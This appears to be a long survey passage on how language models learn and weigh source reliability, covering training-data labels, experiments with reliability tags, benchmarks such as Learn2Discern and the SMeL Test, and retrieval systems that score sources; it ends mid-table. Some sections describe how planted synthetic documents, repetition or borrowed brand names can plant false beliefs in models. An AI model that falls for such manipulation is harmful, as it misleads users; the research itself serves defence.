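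Labelling keeps the documents and adds what the developer knows about them. A label could record that a site was right on 24 of 40 checked medical claims. The main argument for keeping labelled falsehoods is that a model needs to recognise misconceptions to correct them. Labelling also does less damage than deletion if the scoring program wrongly marks down an unpopular but true claim, because the claim stays in the corpus. Work on metadata conditioning suggests that models can learn to associate labels with different kinds of text.

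One argument against labeling documents by reliability is that a label for a whole document doesn't show which sentence is false. Labels can also be wrong or reflect the developer's politics. The safety filter that Feng and colleagues describe, for instance, removes content related to politics along with pornography and advertising. If a model learns to trust text that follows a certain label, a dishonest website could also add that label to its own pages, and the developer would have to strip it from everything the model reads.

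*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models could correctly identify the more trustworthy sources but still repeated claims from the less trustworthy ones.

The experiments so far don't settle the choice, because none compares the answers of models trained on contradictory claims with accurate reliability labels, with shuffled labels, and with no labels. Until one does, a cautious developer could delete obvious spam, label doubtful sources that contain useful material, and keep known falsehoods out of the final unlabelled phase. Errors in that phase could do the most harm, because the model is learning to write without labels, as it will when people use it.

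## What does a model learn when its training documents disagree?

Developers rarely score sources before pretraining, but training itself might lead a model to do something similar, which would be a kind of truth discovery. Suppose an encyclopedia's statements usually fit the other documents in the corpus, while an anonymous forum's usually don't. Absorbing the encyclopedia's statements then helps the model predict the other documents. If the model also learns to recognise encyclopedia text, it might absorb new statements from there more readily, even when no other document confirms them.

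### Learning to favour a reliable tag

The idea goes back to a 2023 preprint, later published as Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. Some documents stated who an alias stood for, and each began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that represented a reliable and an unreliable source. Other documents contained questions and answers about the aliases.

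| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, statement | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage 1, answers in other documents | fit the statement (xyz was a queen) | contradict it (abc lived in the UK) |
| Stage 2, new statement | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Stage 2, answers in other documents | none | none |

After the second stage, the researchers asked the model about the new aliases. It answered as if a statement were true more often when the statement had the reliable tag. They call the differences "small but significant", and the main result held across 20 runs. The model made less use of statements with the unreliable tag when answering, even though it had learned to predict both kinds equally well. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this behaviour.

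The gap depended on how accurate the tags were in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the tags alike. When the tags correctly indicated whether a statement matched the answers in 95% of cases, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false statements. A source could exploit this by earning trust before lying, as it could in a truth discovery program.

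One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind each alias, the gap between the two tags was wider. But the model did better on statements with a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag. A truth discovery program would give a source with a perfect record more weight than an unknown one. The researchers couldn't explain the result, which disappeared when they merged the two stages into one.

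On the direct questions, the effect appeared only when the tag and the alias both came before the person's name. This is partly because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Models also read from left to right, so a tag at the end of a statement can't affect how they process the words before it. Developers who want source labels to influence learning should therefore put them before the text, like the web-address labels in the previous section.

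In Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, but the results for T5 were unclear. Size may matter mainly because the task requires knowledge about famous people. In a simpler task with numbers instead of people, a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch showed a weak version of the effect.

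### Possible mechanisms

One explanation is that learning a statement also improves the model's answers to questions about the same person if the statement and the questions have similar gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes the model's parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen the new statements. Gradients of statements with the reliable tag pointed in directions closer to those of their questions, but the distance between the gradients showed no such pattern, or possibly the opposite one. If this explanation is right, the effect should also weaken when each training step averages over more documents. It did, but the model got worse at everything else too.

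Another hypothesis is that the model stores statements with the two tags differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. The researchers tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. When the model processed a question about an alias, the probe couldn't identify which tag had introduced the alias, although the model showed the effect. A July 2024 blog summary of the work, also titled *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, calls this hypothesis wrong or incomplete as stated.

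The model may also have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't", but that alone doesn't explain why it would learn differently from new statements. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source is reliable because that would explain why its statements fit the other training data. This account doesn't explain how training produces the inference. The paper cites a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues for a similar result.

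### Do the results carry over to ordinary text?

The later experiment closest to truth discovery is in *Formality is Favored* (2024). Li, Cao and colleagues invented 1,000 people and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on biographies that disagreed about their birthplaces, universities and employers. Some biographies began with the name of an invented newspaper, and the newspapers were divided into two groups. For some people, up to nine unattributed biographies supported the first group's version and only one supported the second's. For the others, each group's version appeared once, with no further support.

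As the first group's majority elsewhere grew, the model more often gave a higher probability to that group's version of these unsupported claims. With equal support, it showed almost no preference. The same happened when the groups differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. This resembles the first round of a truth discovery loop and has the same weakness. The people were invented, and the "reliable" newspapers were just the ones that the majority supported.

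The model also had preferences from its original training. When a newspaper-style biography contradicted one written like a novel, it favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons. It favoured newspaper style over social media style in 60.7%, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style. But fine-tuning on data in which newspapers and novels had equal support removed the preference for newspapers, and giving novels a nine-to-one majority reversed it.

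*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that apparent credibility had little effect when the training documents all supported the same claim. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents supporting a false fact, in versions that cited famous experts and institutions, invented ones, or none. The citations made no difference to how far the models accepted the fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Acceptance depended more on whether the documents were consistent and stated the fact directly. Because the documents agreed, this training gave the models no reason to learn which experts to believe.

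An explicit warning may not help either. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe it is true. In an informal experiment described in *gabeorosan's shortform*, models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny the claim, reduced belief significantly. These findings count against keeping labelled falsehoods in a corpus, at least if the label only says that the claim is false.

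Models can also rely too much on labels. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), training problems came with annotations that pointed to an answer, and the more often the annotations were right in training, the more the models followed them. In one comparison, accuracy on school maths problems was 81–87% after training with annotations that were right half the time, but 32–41% after training with more reliable ones. The paper suggests that following the annotation may be easier to learn than solving the problem.

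### The persona hypothesis

Outside such experiments, few documents carry a reliability tag. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models instead infer truthfulness from the kind of author. Authors who tend to be accurate may share other traits, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these authors into a "persona", then continue a text as one of them would.

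Their evidence includes experiments with Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract popular but false answers. Before Alpaca had written a word of its answer, a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which covered unrelated facts. An automatic grader judged 39% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74% after, while human graders judged 32% and 58% truthful. Fine-tuning on false answers instead cut the automatic score to 10%.

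Alpaca learned nothing about the facts in the test from the true answers, so the training must have changed something more general. Practice at answering questions can't alone explain the improvement, because fine-tuning on ordinary trivia or search questions brought none. But part of it could come from a habit specific to this test, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconception questions from another collection, the human-graded score rose only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance.

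To test whether the training data creates personas, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, some authors mostly used the true meaning of every operator, and others mostly used the false one. Given a new author who had used the true meanings of three operators, the model tended to use the true meaning of the fourth, even though it had never seen that author use that operator.

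In another corpus, each author was right about a different pair of operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors. The model assigned the wrong meaning of the fourth operator to the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in training had got that operator wrong. The model therefore relied on authors who were accurate on one subject also being accurate on others, but the accuracy of real sources can vary by topic.

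Probes detected both the true and the false answer in the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating, so the model seems to have computed both and then selected one. If large models do the same, training on contradictory documents may leave both versions available, and later fine-tuning may mainly change which one the model gives. That could explain how a few hundred true answers changed Alpaca's behaviour on unrelated questions.

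### Can a model separate truth from style?

Personas could just be writing styles. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removed style as a clue by training a one-layer model on pairs of claims, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. With probability ρ both claims were true, and otherwise both were random. If the first claim is false, the model should be less confident about the second.

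Under idealised conditions, knowing which kind of pair it is reading improves the model's prediction of the second fact by:

saving in bits = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, when half of the pairs are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned to separate true pairs from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and the signal for truth appeared after about 7,500. When every pair was true, no such signal appeared.

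Llama 3 8B, an existing model, responded to context in a similar way. It assigned about four and a half times as much probability to the correct completion of a third sentence after two true sentences as after two false ones. It had therefore learned from ordinary text, at least to some extent, that false statements tend to appear near each other.

The evidence that false claims cluster in real documents is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which every mentioned event was labelled. Two events in the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as "false". In the one-layer model experiment, "true" meant the most frequent answer. That experiment shows that a model can learn to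 detect departures from the usual answer without relying on style, but it doesn't show that a model can detect when the usual answer is wrong.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed source and style cues from the training data. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the same mistake in every problem of the same type. True and false solutions were equally common and had the same format, so any preference between them had to come from the structure of the errors.

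Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct solutions by comparing the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution. Pair accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the correct solution is more probable. When errors are random, pair accuracy can be high without any such preference, because the total probability of an error is divided among many wrong solutions. Suppose a model has learned only that half of the solutions are wrong, and there are 12 possible errors. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. Pair accuracy is then 100%, although the model has no preference for truth.

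Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have generated:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the possible errors)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gets 50%, no matter how many errors are possible. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | One false rule: share |
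|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 37 points above chance, but the share against all possible errors was only 9 points above chance. The smaller models also spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. Against the single false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Its shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the share for the largest of these models was 49.3%.

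Correct solutions could also do better than their frequency would predict when the errors were random. With four different errors for every correct solution, matching the frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model usually preferred the more common solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

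The pattern also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### Why the false rule survives

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A model can store one false rule compactly, but it has to memorise random errors one by one, so training might favour whichever system of answers is simpler. Two of his experiments did not support this.

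In one experiment, the false rule for each problem was chosen at random from several. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which was the central evidence in the first version of the paper. But the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had only divided its probability between two wrong solutions, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

The other experiment made a single false rule more complicated by having it add a number from a table to the correct product. If complexity mattered, the correct solution's share should have risen as the table grew from 1 entry to 64. It rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the errors the table could produce. The one-entry version is an unexplained exception to the main pattern, because the correct solution had an advantage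 even over a single consistent rule.

Whether the model could predict the error did matter. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors the same and varied the method of choosing among them for the corpus. The last row, with one false rule, has only one possible error per problem.

| How the corpus chose the error | Correct solution's share |
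|---|---|
| at random | 54.5–56.8% |
| by a fixed rule that the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| by the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem | 47.6–49.2% |
| by the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| one false rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |

When the false solutions followed a pattern that the model could easily learn, the correct solution fell from about 5 points above the neutral level to about 7 below it. A 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability when it was compared only with the false solution the model had seen, so the drop doesn't show that the model favoured that false solution. The rest of the loss went to other possible errors. The model may have become less sure of the arithmetic instead of favouring the false pattern, and Krestnikov's saved data can't distinguish these explanations. The corpora also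 contained different problems, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

### From small experiments to frontier models

As in truth discovery, scattered errors do less harm than a shared one, such as the rumour about Barack Obama's birthplace. Training seems to protect a model somewhat against scattered errors but little against shared ones, unless other evidence shows that the sources repeating them are unreliable.

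Larger models may be better at recognising sources, since sensitivity to tags and the preference for newspaper style both grew with size. But when the competing answers followed one consistent rule, the correct solution's share stayed near 50% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. These models are small, the largest being about a tenth the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production systems.

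A frontier model's corpus also contains far more evidence against some falsehoods than Krestnikov's corpora did. A false rule for multiplication would conflict with invoices, physics textbooks and computer code, whereas almost nothing in his corpora contradicted it. When he added chained verification steps to the problems, pair accuracy against the false rule rose, though he didn't measure the share. A wrong date for a minor duke's title conflicts with very little else, so a large corpus gives less protection against that kind of error.

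Most of the evidence on sources comes from fine-tuning, where a model sees a small, uniform dataset several times. In pretraining, the clues to a source's reliability may be billions of words apart. Li, Cao and colleagues left out a pretraining experiment because of its cost. A direct test would plant invented facts from sources with known track records in a large pretraining corpus, then check whether the model favours the more reliable source when only two sources mention a fact and they disagree. The planted errors should include both scattered mistakes and a falsehood that several sources share, since a model that handles the first could still fail on the second.

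## Do language models give more weight to reliable sources they read?

Language models clearly respond to source labels on the claims they read, and most give more weight to a government agency than to an anonymous user. But they barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones, and a weak source's claim can outweigh a stronger source's if it is repeated.

### A test with real news sites

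*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called Learn2Discern. The researchers ask a model a question with a numeric answer, tell it that a named news site gives a figure, and ask again. For example, a model might correctly answer that New York State has 62 counties, then read that a site's figure is 124. It can keep its answer, switch to the site's, or choose a number in between.

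The site's figure is always the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites include equal numbers with high and low reliability ratings at each of three popularity levels. The questions come from trivia collections, search queries, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between how far a model moves its answer and how reliable the site is. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always caused larger moves, and 0 if reliability made no difference. Overall, it was 0.03, while the correlation with popularity was 0.07. The models responded about twice as strongly to popularity as to reliability, but only weakly to either.

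The table gives results for five of the models. Truth discernment is the correlation between how far the model's answer moves and how much closer the site's figure is to the truth than the model's first answer.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer against a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
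| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was better than GPT-4o at resisting false claims but slightly worse at telling sites apart. The larger model had higher source discernment in two of the four pairs compared. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on later models.

The scores understate how much weight the models give to reliable sources, because even an ideal model would score well below 1. A question whose answer is in the millions produces larger moves than one whose answer is 62, whichever site is involved. A model that is sure of a correct answer should also ignore every site that contradicts that answer, so its moves can't show which sites it trusts.

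Ashkinaze and colleagues partly address this by comparing pairs of sites that gave the same figure for the same question. The more reliable site moved the model's answer more in 51% to 52% of pairs, counting ties as half. Ties may hide some ability to tell reliable sites from unreliable ones, since models kept their first answer in about 48% of all trials. For example, if nine in ten pairs were ties, a result of 51% would mean that the more reliable site had the larger effect in 60% of the remaining pairs.

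*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which includes the later model GPT-5.4, uses a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. Several sources in a group chat give conflicting estimates, and the model gives its own:

reliance on a source = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (that source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A result of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it followed the source in question.

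### Misjudging sites or ignoring the judgement

A model could fail this test because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't use that knowledge. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answers more for more reliable sites.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they contained some information about the sites' reliability. Similarly, Yang and Menczer had earlier found a correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings of news outlets and those of human experts, according to *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025).

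With this prompt, the moves correlated at 0.089 with the outside ratings and at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore misjudged many sites and only partly used their own judgements.

The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much the models' ratings of the sites affected their moves. The models rated each site after seeing its claim, so an absurd claim could have lowered both the rating and the move, even if the model knew nothing about the site. If the models' ratings were the only link between the outside ratings and the moves, we would expect a correlation of roughly 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, about twice the 0.089 that the researchers found. This check is rough because they calculated the 0.41 across sites and the other figures across trials.

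The rating prompt improved source discernment, though from a very low level. Another prompt, which presented the task as Bayesian updating and told the model to give reliable sources more weight, also improved it, but the models updated too much overall and abandoned more correct answers. Asking models to reason step by step improved two of the measures of truth, and asking them to check their original answer first made them keep more correct answers.

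A separate experiment in *ConflictScore* found almost no benefit from rating sources first. When the model gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, its score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Does the model just distrust the user?

In Learn2Discern, the model is given only a user's statement that a news site reported a figure, not the site itself. Because the user could be mistaken or lying, a cautious model might discount the claim regardless of the site's reputation.

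Doubt about the user should make all the moves smaller without changing their order, so it shouldn't affect a rank correlation, which depends only on order. A model that believes the user half the time should still move further for a good site than for a bad one. Doubt would fully explain the result only if it made the model ignore the reports or hid the differences between sites.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the objection on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, with 2,000 cases for each model and wording. One new prompt told the model that it had searched the web and verified what the site said. The other presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, and no value differed significantly from zero. This rules out a large effect of the wording for these two small models. But the search result was only one line naming the site and its answer. A real page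 would offer other clues to its quality.

Newer models do react to hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and asked for the probability of a statement about it. He then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study tested 15 combinations of model and settings, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

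In 13 of the 15, the hearsay wording reduced the average move in the expected direction by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average fell from 25.3 points to about 20. The share of moves in the wrong direction also rose, from 9.2% to 11.7% for this model, and a simple discount wouldn't explain that increase.

The objection is therefore plausible for current models, because they can give a claim less weight when someone merely reports it. But Jhang always attributed reported claims to an anonymous "someone", so his results don't show whether these models favour more reliable sources. He also had no standard for how much less weight a reported claim should get.

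### Are outside ratings a fair standard?

The reliability ratings in Learn2Discern combine ratings from several organisations. These ratings largely agree, so the combined score depends less on one organisation's opinion. But the organisations may share criteria or political assumptions, so their errors may not be independent.

The ratings also measure more than the share of a site's claims that are true. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) uses credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and describes them as covering transparency and accuracy. Of those ratings, 51% were categories with no full numerical score. Categories can separate a good newspaper from a hoax site but can't rank two good newspapers.

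A single rating also ignores differences between topics, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge. They chose news sites because those cover many subjects.

The researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so within the experiment the reliable sites were no more accurate than the others, and a model that ignored the site names was no less accurate for doing so. The test measures whether models give more weight to reliable sources, a principle that would help them elsewhere. People seem to want models to follow it. In a survey of American chatbot users, 96% of the 144 who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more when a source is more reliable.

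The ratings are good enough to show that models barely distinguish highly rated sites from poorly rated ones. They give less reason to criticise a model for ranking two respectable newspapers differently from the raters.

### Which kinds of source do models prefer?

Models show much clearer preferences when they compare two sources side by side. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented source and asked the models which value was correct. Since everything was fictional, the models couldn't answer from memory.

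The researchers measured how much adding the source names changed the probability of an answer. In the models' combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, above individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models also tended to give more weight to newspapers with higher circulations and social media users with more followers.

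This is compatible with the results from Learn2Discern. A model can recognise "Civil Registry" as an official source without any information about its record, but telling two news sites apart requires information about both. The models also had no previous answer to maintain. Both studies found a preference for popular sources.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media version extra support against the government version, in three ways.

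| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference, in percentage points | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One table attributed to two users | 6.17 | government |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.90 | social media |
| The same user's table twice | 30.04 | social media |

Showing the models one user's table twice had nearly as much effect as showing them matching tables from two users. Naming both users above a single table had much less effect. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources, even though repeating a table adds no evidence. A retrieval system that returns several copies of a press release could cause the same problem.

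Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and showed it conflicting tables without repetition. They trained a second copy, which saw one of the tables twice, to match the first copy's answer probabilities. The training also penalised the second copy for changing its answers when nothing was repeated.

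The training examples used newspapers and individual people, while the tests used government agencies and social media users. The researchers combined the fine-tuning with a prompt telling the model to consider credibility. When a government table competed with an unattributed one, repetition shifted the model's preference by 9.55 points instead of 45.9, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the government competed with social media users, the repetition effect fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

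The remedy preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, even if that ranking is wrong. Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking suits every context, since interest groups can gain control of institutions and individuals sometimes know better. The training could also discard real corroboration, as deduplication can. The experiments used short tables and multiple-choice questions, so the method still needs testing on ordinary documents.

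### Preferences among real brands

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 models choose which information to show a user. The researchers presented equivalent news stories or research papers under the names of different sources and asked the models which was better. The larger models in particular had strong preferences among real outlets, journals and shops.

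Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject, which suggests that a model can treat a source as an authority on one subject and not on another. When the researchers labelled papers as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, models chose the health papers 96% of the time and the computer vision papers 19% of the time.

The labels also influenced choices among real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, models chose among three articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

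Models' statements about sources didn't consistently predict which ones they chose, so asking a model to rate websites can't replace testing how it uses them. A source's name also affected their choices more than it should. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its account name on X. A dishonest site might gain trust by imitating a well-known name. The study measured preference, not accuracy, so it doesn't show when favouring a brand leads to better information.

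### Recognising a bad source but using it anyway

The SMeL Test by Ahdritz and Kleiman shows how much the task matters. They generated documents about fictional subjects in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled them with matching web addresses. In the prompts, they warned models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

In the first task, only a dubious document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. In the second, a good document and a bad one disagreed about a number. In the third, the model had to summarise a subject without using facts from the bad document. The table shows the range of error rates across sources.

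| Model | Only a dubious document | Two documents that disagree | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

Models usually chose the better of two documents, but the same models often repeated a bad document when it was the only one with an answer. Models that reason before answering did especially well when documents disagreed, with o3 making errors at most 8% of the time for all but one pair of sources. Reasoning helped much less in summaries, where the model didn't have to compare the two documents. Gemini sometimes noted early in its reasoning that a source was fiction but still included the source's invented facts in the summary.

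Writing style may have made the synthetic documents easier to judge. The researchers also inserted conflicting facts into real news articles, whose styles were more alike. GPT-4o's error rate on these articles was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on similar synthetic documents, and Gemini's was 24%, compared with 9%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have different error rates.

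### Giving the model a track record

Many of these failures could occur because models don't know a source's record or don't recall it when they need it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) avoided this problem by putting the record in the prompt. Six models read a log of river forecasts by two people in a fictional village. One forecaster had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10.

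All six models gave a new forecast a higher probability when it came from the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5. For comparison, suppose a forecast starts at even odds, and we add one right and one wrong answer to each forecaster's record. Their estimated reliabilities are then 19/22 = 0.86 and 11/22 = 0.5, so the difference should be about 36 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, at 37.8 points, while GPT-5's difference was about half the expected size, at 19.3.

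Guan also tested how far the models extended this trust by having the forecasters explain events in the village, such as a recurring fever. Five of the models gave 18 to 30 points more credence to natural explanations, such as conditions in the goat pens, when they came from the better forecaster. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. Llama's credence in either kind of explanation barely depended on which forecaster gave it.

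The spiritual explanations started with probabilities close to zero, which could have left little room for differences. To check this, Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where people accept that spirits exist. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models but disappeared in Qwen3.5, so most of the models seemed to take into account what the record was evidence for. Even so, they counted success at river forecasts as evidence about the cause of a fever, which is a weak connection, and a website could exploit this by being accurate on easy subjects.

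GPT-5 was tested in both this study and Learn2Discern. It used an explicit record but barely responded to the reputations of real news sites. The tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that models need better information about sources, which supports computing reliability outside the model and putting it in the prompt. Other cues would still influence the model, however. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models given conflicting summaries, figures and forecasts followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit statements about reliability.

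## How can a retrieval system estimate reliability itself?

Language models make poor use of what they know about sources, so several research groups use the software around the model to score sources instead. The software then takes a vote or passes only the better documents to the model. Some systems score sources in advance and keep the scores. Others score only the pages retrieved for one question, based on how much the pages agree with one another or on features such as date and authority.

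### Scoring sources in advance

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies truth discovery to RAG. The system, called RA-RAG, stores each source's documents separately so that it can put the same question to every source. It estimates reliability in five steps:

1. It turns claims in the documents into test questions. A page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?"
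2. A language model answers each question once per source, reading only that source's documents. A checking program replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
3. The system groups answers with the same meaning and takes a vote, in which all sources start with equal weight.
4. Each source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know".
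5. Each source gets a new weight of N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and the system repeats the vote until the weights settle.

N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. A source that picked blindly among N answers would be right 1/N of the time and have a weight of zero. With nine sources (N = 9), a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.3 gives 1.7. But if the question has only two possible answers, N should be 2, because with N = 9 a source that tosses a coin would get a weight of 3.5 instead of zero.

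When a user asks a question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four sources have given an answer. It then takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two sources give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. An unweighted vote would wrongly pick 2018. The estimated reliabilities are 0.26 and 0.32 for the sources that give 2018, and 0.89 for the one that gives 2017. With six sources, 2017 wins the weighted vote by 4.34 to 1.48.

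Hwang and colleagues tested the system on simulated sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. They used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to measure accuracy. The table shows that stopping at four answers saves a lot of computation and lowers accuracy only slightly.

| Sources | Accuracy when asking all | Accuracy when stopping at four answers | Model calls when stopping at four |
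|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.727 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 8.7 |

The four sources must contain relevant information. When the system consulted the four most reliable of the 1,000 sources regardless of relevance, accuracy fell to 0.689.

In a harsher test with nine sources, some were right only 10% of the time and the rest were right 90% of the time. Majority voting got much worse once more than four sources were bad, while RA-RAG still performed well. As with other truth discovery loops, RA-RAG's resistance to bad sources depends on those sources giving different wrong answers.

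The researchers also scored two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini read up to 20 Google News results and then judged whether the claim was true. The last column shows how often a program would be right if it gave every claim from a source the more common verdict for that source.

| Source | Claims | Share true | Estimated reliability | Correct verdicts | Same verdict every time |
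|---|---|---|---|---|---|
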